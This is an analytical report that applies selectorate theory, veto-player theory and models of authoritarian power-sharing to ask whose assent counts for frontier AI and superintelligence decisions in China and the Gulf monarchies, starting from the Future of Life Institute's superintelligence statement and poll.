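# Whose assent matters for frontier AI decisions in authoritarian states

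## The public buy-in condition and the problem of authoritarian states

A frontier AI project comprises the money, chips, electricity, training and release decision behind one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Several of the companies that run such projects openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some scientists and campaigners want governments to forbid its development until the public strongly supports it. This buy-in condition presumes that the public can refuse. People in authoritarian states cannot, because they can neither vote the government out nor organise against its policies. Somebody in those states still approves the chips and the budgets. Selectorate theory, which explains what rulers do by whose backing they need, and the wider study of elite politics can help identify who that is, above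 all in China and the Gulf monarchies.

### The Statement and its poll

The best-known version of the condition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both wide agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The only other text is a short preamble listing the feared harms, from economic obsolescence to human extinction. The signatories name no agency, treaty or law to carry out the ban.

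Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of that month, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Two prominent Chinese scientists also signed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*: Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, counts Yao among the leading figures of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI institutions that represents the country abroad and advises its government. His signature is evidence that a person with access to officials can share the worry, but it doesn't show what Chinese citizens think.

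Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results of an American poll that the institute published alongside the Statement. The polling firm interviewed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, weighted the sample to match the national population, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", close to the Statement's superintelligence, which mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. They then chose how it should be developed. The firm counted respondents as "not bought in" if they wanted the technology never developed, or developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe, and as "bought in" if they would leave development to normal business processes or have it happen as quickly as possible. On superhuman AI, 64% were not bought in, 16% were bought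 in, and another 16% fell into a group the firm labelled ambiguous. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who said "never" and 34% who would wait for confirmation of safety.

The organizers claimed more than these numbers support. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that only 5% of respondents wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That 95% includes the roughly 11% who were content with ordinary commercial development and everyone who was ambiguous or unsure. The 64%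 figure is more reliable, but it comes from a single poll that a campaigning organization released in support of its own proposal.

### What "strong public buy-in" leaves open

The drafters did not say whose public has to agree. In the same press release, Hardin quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, who complained that AI developers had never asked humanity for permission and said the institute had. But Bryson Gillette's interviewers had asked Americans. If each country's public decides for the developers in that country, one country could lift the ban while its neighbours, who would share the danger, still opposed lifting it. If humanity as a whole decides, somebody has to find out what more than a billion people in China want.

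The condition also sets no threshold for "strong" public buy-in. If scientists reached a consensus on safety, the 34% of Americans who were waiting for confirmation might join the 16% already bought in. That would be half the adult population, with 30% still opposed on any terms, and it is unclear whether half counts as "strong". When Bryson Gillette asked in the same poll who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations at the top. Many of the people whose buy-in the condition requires would apparently rather leave the decision to experts.

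The third gap concerns the judge, and critics objected to it early. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collected the first exchanges. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued that no version of the ban precise enough to enforce would be pleasant to sign. He thought that without worldwide coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and he feared that such coordination would give a global body nearly unchecked power. Tegmark replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child-labour rules are far easier to implement.

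Tegmark's analogy works better for the ban than for the buy-in condition. Campaigners can agree on a goal and leave the definitions to legislators. But buy-in is the test for ending the ban, so whoever applies it has to know what counts as buy-in.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, turns the prohibition into a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as its first members. China's agreement would in practice be its government's agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan opens some routes to authoritarian abuse, but they expect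 less abuse under it than on the present course.

### Where the public cannot refuse

China is a one-party state, where the ruling party allows no rival to compete for power. Saudi Arabia and the emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates are ruling monarchies, where the monarch and his relatives choose the ministers and make the final decisions, whereas in Britain or Spain an elected government does so.

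Suppose a survey firm finds that 80% of Chinese adults favour building superintelligence. Some respondents will have given the answer that felt safe, and nearly all will have formed their views from censored news. Better survey methods might correct for part of this. The larger problem, which better methods could not fix, is that 80% support amounts to permission only if 80% opposition would have delayed the project. A majority opposed to the project would have no competitive election or independent court through which to constrain the officials who approve data centres. Rulers in authoritarian states do watch public opinion and sometimes give way to it, but they choose when.

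Democratic publics have less control over AI than the word "refuse" suggests. Most of Bryson Gillette's respondents were not bought in, yet 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. Americans who object can still vote, sue, strike and fund an opposing candidate, though their majority may lose anyway.

The imaginary Chinese survey lacks assent, which here means agreement by someone whose refusal would have changed the decision. A signature or a cheer is not assent if the project would have gone ahead unaltered without it. Veto players, the people or bodies whose refusal is enough to stop a decision, give assent when they agree, but others can too. A ministry that could delay a data centre by a year, or force the builders to halve it, gives assent when it agrees, even though it could not have stopped the project.

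Campaigners cannot set all this aside, because China, an authoritarian state, is only about half a year behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that rates models on a single capability index, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those data run to December 2025, and later measurements are similar. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from the previous December. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months in late 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the gap could reach nine months,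 with Chinese laboratories under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

Half a year remains the better working figure for the American lead, although one benchmark suggests a smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models just 3% behind their American rivals on LiveBench, a set of test questions and tasks, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's best score was 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. That result can be consistent with a half-year lead, because a two-point gap on one test can still take months to close. Only three of the top 15 models on the test were Chinese.

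Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect that the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China both halted but enforced nothing elsewhere. By Epoch's count, none of the Gulf monarchies has produced a frontier model, but they have energy and state investment funds, and they want to host large data centres. They matter as suppliers of the resources that AI projects need, and a treaty that tracks chips would need their cooperation.

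### The decision to build is a chain

Officials and managers approve the next data centre, funding round or model, and no official in Beijing or Abu Dhabi is likely to be asked to approve superintelligence itself. A frontier AI project passes through at least four of these narrower decisions, and somebody could refuse at any of them.

At the first stage, a developer needs thousands of specialised chips and a grid connection to run them. Scher and colleagues base their verification scheme on this stage because the chips are expensive and the supply chain is concentrated. Their draft forbids anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Refusal at this stage can come from abroad. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, and restricts which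 chips Chinese companies may buy.

Chinese AI companies also need the assent of their funders. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst cited by The Business Times, thinks the Chinese industry could stay unprofitable until 2030. Unprofitable companies depend on money from investors, a richer parent company or the state, any of which can refuse.

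Then somebody commits the chips to a training run, whose size engineers measure by the total number of arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ by the estimate they use, so a comparable run would be illegal under their draft. They would also restrict some research, because better algorithms yield more capable models from the same chips. A training run therefore depends on the researchers who improve the algorithms as well as the managers who schedule the hardware.

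The last stage is release. The company can keep the model in-house, sell access to it, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Most of the Chinese developers publish their best models, and nobody can recall a published model. For superintelligence, though, a refusal at this stage comes late, because the Statement's signatories want to prohibit development, and a company or ministry that doesn't release a system still has it.

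### Four questions for each group

A group may hold one link of this chain and have no say over the rest, and a ruler may find a way around it. If private investors decline, a state fund can pay. To sort the groups whose assent matters from those whose agreement is decoration, one can ask the same four questions of party leaders, ministries, soldiers, security services, scientists, company founders and royal relatives:

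1. Can the group start the project?
2. Can it stop the project?
3. Can the ruler replace it for refusing?
4. Does the project need the group in order to go ahead?

This test is home-made. It comes from none of the works cited here, and it yields judgements, with no score at the end.

The answers have to be read together. A minister may have the legal power to withhold a permit, which is a yes to the second question, but his refusal only delays the permit by half a day if the ruler can replace him that same day with someone who signs. The fourth question covers people with no formal say, such as engineers. If nobody else can do the work, their refusal stops it as surely as a ministry's would, provided that enough of them refuse together. The third question can have different answers for an individual and for a group, because one engineer can usually be replaced but a whole team may not be.

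The best evidence that someone's assent mattered is a refusal that changed a project, but authoritarian governments have good reason to keep refusals quiet. Most of the available evidence will therefore be approvals, which are harder to interpret because a signature doesn't show whether the official was free to refuse.

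## What selectorate theory says about whose support a ruler needs

Whether an official in a dictatorship is free to refuse depends largely on how easily the ruler can replace him. Selectorate theory offers a way to work this out. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues set out the theory in their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while corrupt and warlike ones keep it. They assume that all leaders want to stay in power, and they trace the differences between governments to the number of people a leader must satisfy to do so.

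### The coalition and the selectorate

The selectorate model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) divides a country's residents by their part in choosing the leader. Everyone with some say belongs to the selectorate, whose size is S. In a democracy this is the electorate, and in an autocracy it is the people whose party membership or military rank lets them hope to install or remove a leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep. In an autocracy it is often a small group of powerful people.

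A leader holds the coalition together with two kinds of reward. Private goods, such as a state-granted monopoly or a share of the bribes, go only to his supporters. Public goods, such as national security or the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a simple example to show why the size of a leader's coalition matters. A leader has $1,000, and if she spends it all on a public good, every resident gets something worth $20. If her coalition has 10 members, she could instead give each of them $100, which they would prefer. A coalition of 100 would prefer the public good, because she could give each member only $10. The two options are worth the same to members when the coalition has 50 people. Precautions that protect the whole population from a dangerous AI system are a public good, so a ruler who relies on few supporters has little reason to pay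 for them unless those supporters want the precautions for themselves.

### Why a challenger cannot promise a place

The model is a game played in rounds. In each round, the ruler names a coalition and says what its members will get, a challenger does the same for a rival coalition, and the members of the selectorate choose between the two. To win, the challenger must draw away enough supporters to leave the ruler with fewer than W, and assemble at least W backers of his own. His best plan is to approach the ruler's least attached supporter, fill the rest of his coalition with outsiders, and offer to spend the entire treasury on its members.

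The challenger's offer lasts only one round. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that each member of the selectorate has some affinity with each leader, such as friendship or a shared ideology. Everyone knows who is close to the ruler, but nobody learns who is close to the challenger until he has taken office, when he rebuilds his coalition from those people. A deserter therefore collects one large payment and afterwards has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in the coalition. The lower this ratio, called the loyalty norm, the more a supporter risks by deserting.

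The challenger could solve this problem if he could sign an enforceable contract. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016), a review of the mathematical work on dictatorship, points out that dictatorships lack the institutions that make political promises binding in a democracy, above all independent high courts. The ruler cannot make binding promises either, but his supporters need less reassurance because he chose them for being close to him.

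### The price of a supporter

A one-round simplification gives the basic result. It leaves out public goods and the deserter's one-time payment, and it supposes that a new ruler would share everything he has, R, equally among his W supporters. Each would get R/W. A deserter has a W/S chance of being among them, so he can expect

(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S.

The ruler has to pay each supporter at least R/S to keep their support. Paying all W supporters this minimum costs W × R/S, which leaves the ruler with R(1 − W/S).

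Suppose a ruler has resources R of 1,000 and needs the support of W = 10 people. In a party state with a selectorate of 1,000, each supporter gets 1 and the ruler keeps 990. In a monarchy where only 20 relatives and notables have a say, each supporter gets 50 and the ruler keeps 500. The monarch's supporters get 50 times as much because the monarch has so few others to choose from. Real selectorates are harder to count, and a party with millions of members may have far fewer who could plausibly help choose a leader.

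Leaders want a large selectorate, while members of their coalition want a small one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders most prefer an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections, since almost anyone could then replace a disloyal supporter. In a monarchy, coalition members, like the king, at first also want the coalition itself to be small, because every newcomer dilutes their share.

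The simplification exaggerates the gap between the two rulers. In the full model the rounds repeat, and a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about later ones. If only private goods count and people value each unit of money equally, the condition that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive reduces to a total payment of

R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

in each round. At δ = 0.9 this comes to about 101 in the party state and 182 in the monarchy, so the rulers keep roughly 899 and 818. The monarch still pays more, though the difference is far smaller than the one between 990 and 500. The formula also has the odd consequence that patient supporters earn less than impatient ones, because the challenger's one-time payment tempts them less.

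*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) disputes the statistics behind the theory's broader claims about democracy, but this derivation doesn't depend on those statistics.

### An AI project that the supporters fear

The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. A ruler wants to run a frontier AI project. The project would give each of his ten supporters a benefit worth 2, perhaps through contracts for their relatives, but expose each to an expected harm of 20 (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). A challenger promises to cancel the project, and the supporters believe him. The example excludes the cost of chips and power.

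The project adds 2 to a loyal supporter's payoff and subtracts 20, so he ends up with 18 less than his pay. A supporter who deserts expects R/S and no project. To keep each supporter, the ruler must therefore pay him R/S + 18. That is 19 in the party state, which leaves the ruler 810, and 68 in the monarchy, which leaves him 320.

In both countries the project costs the ruler 180, or 18 for each of his ten supporters, and he will go ahead if he expects to gain more than that. The size of the selectorate doesn't change this cost, but it limits how much harm he can afford to compensate. The treasury holds 100 for each supporter. The party leader can compensate for a net harm of up to 99 per supporter before the money runs out, while the monarch can compensate for only 50.

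The ruler's calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. If ten million other residents also face an expected harm of 20 each, their total harm is 200 million, but the ruler still pays only 180 to compensate his ten supporters. In a country where the leader needs 500 supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000, compensation at 18 each would come to 9,000, nine times the treasury, and he would have to drop the project or lose office. Each of the 500 has no more influence than each of the ten, but there are too many of them to buy off. If an AI system did the work of half the ten supporters, the bill would fall to 90.

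Outsiders do have one way to influence the ruler, which is revolt. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) extends the theory by adding the threat of revolution to the ruler's calculations. A threatened ruler can appease the population with more public goods, or he can take away those that help people organise, such as free assembly and free information. His choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. Harm to outsiders from an AI project would matter to him to the extent that it made revolt more likely, and even then he might respond with censorship and leave the project unchanged.

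### If the challenger would build it too

The example changes a good deal if the challenger would continue the project and the same people would receive the benefit of 2 under either man. A deserter then expects R/S minus the same 18, so the harm cancels out. Pay returns to 1 and 50, and the rulers keep 990 and 500, the same as if nobody had minded the project.

The supporters' fear can still affect the ruler's choice, because they will stay for less money if he cancels the project. When the challenger would build, cancelling is worth 18 to each supporter, so the monarch can cut each man's pay from 50 to 32 and save 180 in total. The party leader pays each supporter only 1, so he can save at most 10.

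| Ruler | Challenger | Party state: pay per supporter | Party state: ruler keeps | Monarchy: pay per supporter | Monarchy: ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | No project | 1 | 990 | 50 | 500 |
| Builds | Would cancel | 19 | 810 | 68 | 320 |
| Builds | Would continue | 1 | 990 | 50 | 500 |
| Cancels | Would build | 0 | 1,000 | 32 | 680 |

The monarch thus gives up 180 by building the project, whether or not his rival would cancel it. The party leader gives up 180 if his rival would cancel it but only 10 if the rival wouldn't. Supporters who are easy to replace have influence over the project only while somebody who opposes it has a real chance of taking power.

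Supporters who want an AI project cancelled may struggle to find a challenger they can trust to cancel it. His promise to cancel is no more binding than his promise of a place in his coalition, because once in office he could collect the same gains from the project as his predecessor. Supporters would have to believe that he fears the technology more than the ruler does, or wants it less. A known record of opposition would help convince them, but it would also give the ruler a reason to keep him away from power.

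### When the harm is extinction

If the harm is human extinction, the ruler suffers it too. He then has to subtract his own 20 as well as the 180 he pays his supporters, so the project must be worth more than 200 to him. This is the most hopeful case for the outsiders, because a ruler who fears for his own life may stop a project that also threatens theirs. But he still counts only eleven lives, so he may accept a risk that would look absurd if he had to count ten million.

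A risk of extinction also makes compensation less useful, because supporters benefit from it only if they survive. Suppose each supporter values staying alive at 200, on top of whatever he earns, and the project has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The expected harm is still 20, but his pay is now worth something only in the 90% of cases in which he survives, so it has to rise from 19 to about 21 in the party state and from 68 to about 76 in the monarchy. Even if the ruler gave away the whole treasury, the monarch's supporters would desert once the risk passed about 17%, and the party leader's once it passed about 33%. These percentages depend on the invented value of 200, but the monarch's supporters would desert first at other values too, because the party leader's supporters have a worse alternative and so tolerate more risk.

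All of this assumes that the supporters believe in the danger. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of recent research, Egorov and Sonin (2026) observe that dictators almost always end up badly informed and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. Competent subordinates are more likely to betray a dictator, so he has a reason to avoid them. If a ruler has picked his ten supporters for loyalty, they may be poor judges of a technical risk, and a supporter who thinks the risk is zero will not ask for extra pay.

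Fear of extinction gives supporters a reason to oppose the project only if cancelling it would also remove the danger. If a foreign developer would build an equally dangerous system anyway, supporters face the 20 whatever their ruler does, so they may as well have the 2. They could then support the project even if they sincerely fear extinction. An enforced international halt would give them a reason to oppose it again.

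### Why a coalition member is not yet a veto player

The winning coalition consists of the people who can bring down the ruler. Who can stop a particular decision is a separate question, which political scientists usually answer by looking for veto players. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, distinguishes veto players established by the constitution, such as a president or an upper house, from parties whose votes a governing coalition needs.

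More veto players generally make policy harder to change, especially if they disagree widely. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) adds two refinements. The agenda setter, the player who makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the others, can choose his favorite among the options they would accept. Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, a veto player whose preferences lie among those of the others adds no further restriction.

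An invented example illustrates both. A country has 10 large data centres. The leader wants 40, the science minister 30 and the finance minister 20. All three must agree to any change, and each prefers whichever number is closer to his own. The finance minister will accept anything up to 30, which is as far above his ideal as the present 10 is below it, so the leader proposes 30 and gets it. The science minister would have accepted up to 50, so his veto doesn't affect the result. If the leader can replace the finance minister with someone who agrees with him, he can get 40.

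The dismissal connects the two theories, because a member of the winning coalition whom the ruler can replace has no veto alone, whatever their formal position. In the party state of the earlier example, 990 people have a say in choosing the leader but receive no private goods. If one of the ten supporters objects to the AI project, the ruler can offer that supporter's place to any of the 990. They will suffer the harm anyway if the project goes ahead, so taking the place would leave them better off even at the old pay of 1. The monarch has only ten outsiders to choose from and may not trust any of them.

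The ten supporters are in a stronger position together. If they all leave at the same time and a challenger is ready to take over, the ruler loses power. They could therefore act as what Tsebelis calls a collective veto player, provided they agreed that the project was worth confronting the ruler over. But most members of a ruler's coalition will care more about many other things than about data centres.

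A veto player can also be outside the coalition. For example, a minister who can withhold a permit may do nothing to keep the ruler in office. Tsebelis (1995) counts only one veto player in dominant-party systems, and if that is right, the minister's decision matters little unless the party backs him. Formal powers are a poor guide in any case because, as Gehlbach and colleagues stress, much of authoritarian politics consists of getting around the official rules.

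Neither theory has an obvious place for engineers. In the selectorate model, the ruler's resources already exist, and nobody has to be persuaded to produce them. Tsebelis looks for veto players in constitutions and party systems. Both theories may therefore leave out a team that the project cannot do without.

### When supporters can restrain a ruler

In the basic selectorate model, a challenger is always available, and supporters can desert the ruler as easily as casting a vote. In practice, supporters who turn against a dictator may have to arrest him. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) starts from this difficulty. In Svolik's model, the dictator and the ruling coalition share power in a setting where influence must rest on a credible threat of violence. The dictator can use his position to gain power at the coalition's expense, and the coalition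 can try to deter him by threatening a coup.

Supporters find the threat of a coup hard to use well because they don't see everything the dictator does. If he moves a general to another province, the transfer may be routine or a first step towards getting rid of the general's friends. A failed coup could cost the plotters their lives, so they have good reason to let doubtful cases pass. But if the transfer was part of a power grab, the dictator is now stronger and has less to fear from the next threat. As Gehlbach and colleagues summarise the model, this combination of poor information and unenforceable promises can end in personal autocracy.

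Svolik separates contested dictatorships, where the coalition can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler, from established ones, where he has become too powerful for that. A committee might approve the same AI budget in either. In a contested dictatorship its approval could be assent, because the ruler has to worry about how its members would respond if he overrode them. In an established dictatorship the members aren't protected by the threat of removing him. That threat is real in many countries. Coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, by a count of Svolik's that Egorov and Sonin cite.

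Supporters strong enough to remove a ruler may still fail to do so because they cannot trust each other. Gehlbach and colleagues explain this with a 2008 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors. In the model, each member of a ruling group has some amount of power, and any set of members can expel the rest if it has more combined power than they do. Nobody can promise not to expel his partners later.

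A group of three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 is stable. The two weaker members could expel the strongest, but the member with 4 would then expel the member with 3, who therefore refuses to take part. If a fourth member with 10 joins, the original three expel him, because they have 12 between them and know that they can live with one another afterwards. Gehlbach and colleagues liken his fate to that of Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief whom the rest of the leadership eliminated after Stalin's death. If there is also a fifth member with 20, who stands for Stalin, he survives. The other four have 22 between them and could defeat him, but the member with 10 can see that he would be expelled next, so he refuses to help. Without him, the other three have only 12.

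Four such men might all fear an AI project and be able to veto it by acting together, yet still let it proceed. A ruler who wanted the project would not have to pay them much to accept it, as long as each feared his colleagues more than the AI.

Lasting institutions can help supporters keep their share of power. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that some dictators set up parties, councils and parliaments that may constrain them partly because these bodies make power-sharing more stable. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that a dictator's deal with his ruling clique is credible if the party really controls access to political posts and everyone expects it to last. The dictator gains too, because people with a secure future in the party have less reason to plot against him.

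A coalition member who dislikes a project risks less by objecting if the party decides who holds which post, because the ruler cannot simply give his place to one of 990 others. Factions may protect him in a similar way. Egorov and Sonin report that many dictatorships are in practice a balance between factions, none of which can defeat the rest, and a ruler who dismisses a member of one faction has to deal with all its other members. In a personalist regime, where the leader makes the appointments himself and no party or army can restrain him, he can replace the ten supporters one at a time.

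## What cross-country data show about elites restraining rulers

If supporters can restrain a ruler, he should make different choices from a ruler who answers to nobody. Political scientists have looked for such differences in data on most of the world's countries. None of their tests concerns AI, but the closest ones compare dictatorships by how often they start military conflicts and whether they pursue nuclear weapons. The results suggest that who a ruler's supporters are, and whether they would keep their positions without him, affect his choices at least as much as how many supporters he has.

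### How researchers estimate W and S

No government publishes a list of the people who keep its leader in power, so for their 2003 book, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues inferred W and S from each country's institutions. They built both measures from existing data on democracy, according to Clarke and Stone, notably the Polity IV score, which rates how democratic a government's institutions are. W could take five values and S three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues called the measures crude but expected them to show the general pattern.

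Countries with larger coalitions did better on most of what selectorate theory counts as public goods. *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2013) lists the main findings: more spending on education and health care, more childhood immunisation, less illiteracy, better access to clean water, longer lives and faster economic growth. Some estimated effects were very large. The largest type of coalition was associated with nearly 13.5 more years of life than the smallest. Leaders who drew a small coalition from a large selectorate stayed in office longest.

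These data cannot test a prediction that matters for comparing China with the Gulf. The monarch in the earlier example had to pay his supporters more than the party leader did only because of the loyalty norm, W/S. But W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99 in the 2003 data (1 would mean they always move together), so a regression cannot separate their effects.

### Coalition size or democracy?

Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, and coalition size (W) has a correlation of about 0.8 with democracy scores. People in democracies might live longer because of a free press or fair courts, whatever the size of the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tried to control for democracy, that is, to compare countries with similar democracy scores but different coalition sizes. Clarke and Stone found that the controls did not work.

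The mistake was a step called residualization. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicted each country's democracy score from its W and S, then put only the remainder, the part of the score that the prediction missed, into the regression. This remainder is uncorrelated with W, so the regression attributes to W everything that W and democracy have in common. Clarke and Stone prove that the estimated effect of W is then the same as if nobody had controlled for democracy. In a simple regression on government spending, they got 7.76 for W with or without the remainder.

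A regression on national savings shows how far this can distort a result. The original coefficient on W was 12.64. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had used remainders for two controls, democracy and the logarithm of GDP. Each one shifts the coefficient on W by the control's own effect on savings, multiplied by the amount the control rises with W:

- democracy: −7.74 × 1.01 ≈ −7.8
- GDP: 6.24 × 3.69 ≈ 23.0

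Together they add about 15.2 to the coefficient. Without that error, it falls from 12.64 to −2.58, which is not statistically different from zero. The correction also reversed the headline result on government spending, so larger coalitions were associated with lower spending.

Clarke and Stone reran 70 estimates from the book's two central empirical chapters. With the real control variables, 28 lost statistical significance and five became significant in the opposite direction. Residualization had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The life expectancy estimate was more than four times too large, so the 13.5 years would fall to less than 3.5. When Clarke and Stone used a different measure of W/S, two results supported the theory, ten contradicted it, and 17 were inconclusive. They acknowledged that the theory could still be correct and that problems with the data could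 explain the results.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied the same month in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of residualization but not the critics' conclusion. Their new tests, which did not use residualization, covered 31 public goods and private benefits. Coalition size was significant in the predicted direction for 28 of them, and for 25 it explained more of the variation than the other aspects of democracy did.

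The two sides disagree about what to control for. If competitive elections make a coalition large, then a democracy score partly measures W, and controlling for the whole score removes some of the effect the theory predicts. Morrow and colleagues therefore controlled only for elements of democracy other than W, which is reasonable if one can tell which elements those are. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical after the reply because the measure of W overlaps heavily with political rights and political competition. Hanson had found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W helps explain public goods once those two are accounted for.

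Whoever is right, much of the evidence from these tests comes from differences between democracies and dictatorships. The tests could all have succeeded without showing that members of one dictator's coalition have more influence than members of another's.

### The newer measure of coalition size

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced the old five-value W with a much finer one based on V-Dem, which surveys experts on the political institutions of nearly every country since 1789. The new W combines four ratings: the autonomy of the body that oversees elections, the autonomy of opposition parties, how few barriers parties face, and how open the succession is. The succession rating is the highest of three ratings, for hereditary, military and single-party succession, with its sign reversed.

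The calculation has two steps. Each rating becomes a standard score z, its distance from the average of all countries and years, measured in standard deviations. Then

w = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) / 4

W = (w − lowest w) / (highest w − lowest w)

so that W runs from 0 for the most closed government in the data to 1 for the most open. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared this W with eight common indicators of regime type, using each to explain 30 measures of what governments provide. The new W generally did better, even when they looked only at non-democracies. This partly answers the complaint that W merely separates democracies from the rest.

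The new W still isn't a count of people, and its treatment of succession is poorly suited to showing whose assent matters. A monarchy where relatives choose the heir and a party state where senior officials choose the leader can get the same succession rating, because only the highest of the three scores counts. If neither tolerates opposition parties, both will also score low on the other ratings. Their W may then be almost the same, although a royal cousin and a party official are not equally easy to replace. A party leader could also gain the power to dismiss his colleagues at will without changing any of the four ratings. W could therefore stay the same during Svolik's shift from a contested to an established dictatorship, even though that shift determines whether a committee's approval is assent.

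The measure is better suited to tracking how rulers open or close their governments. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) estimates each leader's risk of facing a revolution or a coup in a given year from the leader's health and time in office, the economy and the country's institutions. It then compares W the year before with W two years after. Leaders tended to enlarge the coalition when the masses were the greater threat and to shrink it when the elites were. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did.

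A ruler who sees a coup coming will try to prevent it, so a decade without a coup doesn't show that his supporters were powerless. He may have dropped a policy they hated, or he may have purged them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect purges to be the usual response when the danger comes from inside the coalition. Supporters strong enough to frighten a ruler over an AI project could therefore be purged before they could refuse it.

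### Why China fits the theory badly

Gallagher and Hanson tested the theory against Communist governments and found that it predicts they will all resemble North Korea, where a narrow elite rules harshly and does little for the general welfare. China and Vietnam also have narrow elites and repressive politics, but they have had fast growth, large reductions in poverty and wide access to world markets. Capitalist dictatorships in East Asia had done much the same before them. Because the theory explains policy by the size of the coalition, it has trouble explaining why governments with small coalitions behave so differently.

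One source of the trouble is that, in the version of the model that includes revolt, a ruler chooses a single overall level of public goods, so he cannot provide more schools and hospitals without also allowing more free speech and a freer press. The Chinese government plainly can provide the former while restricting the latter. Precautions against a dangerous AI system might be similar, in that a ruler could fund them while censoring all discussion of the danger. The theory therefore gives less reason for pessimism about public safety under small coalitions than the model suggests.

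The model also gives every member of the selectorate the same preferences, so it doesn't matter which of them are in the coalition. Gallagher and Hanson argue that composition matters at least as much as size, because a narrow coalition may want economic development, or may want something for itself that happens to bring development about. Ten supporters with shares in data centres would probably make different decisions about an AI project than ten provincial leaders who expect to face the newly unemployed, even though W is the same for both groups.

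*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (Gallagher and Hanson 2015) goes further and questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" are useful terms at all in countries where formal institutions for transferring power are absent or have no effect. It calls the theory "a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule". The 2022 measure improves on the data the paper criticized, but it cannot meet this objection because it also infers the coalition from formal institutions.

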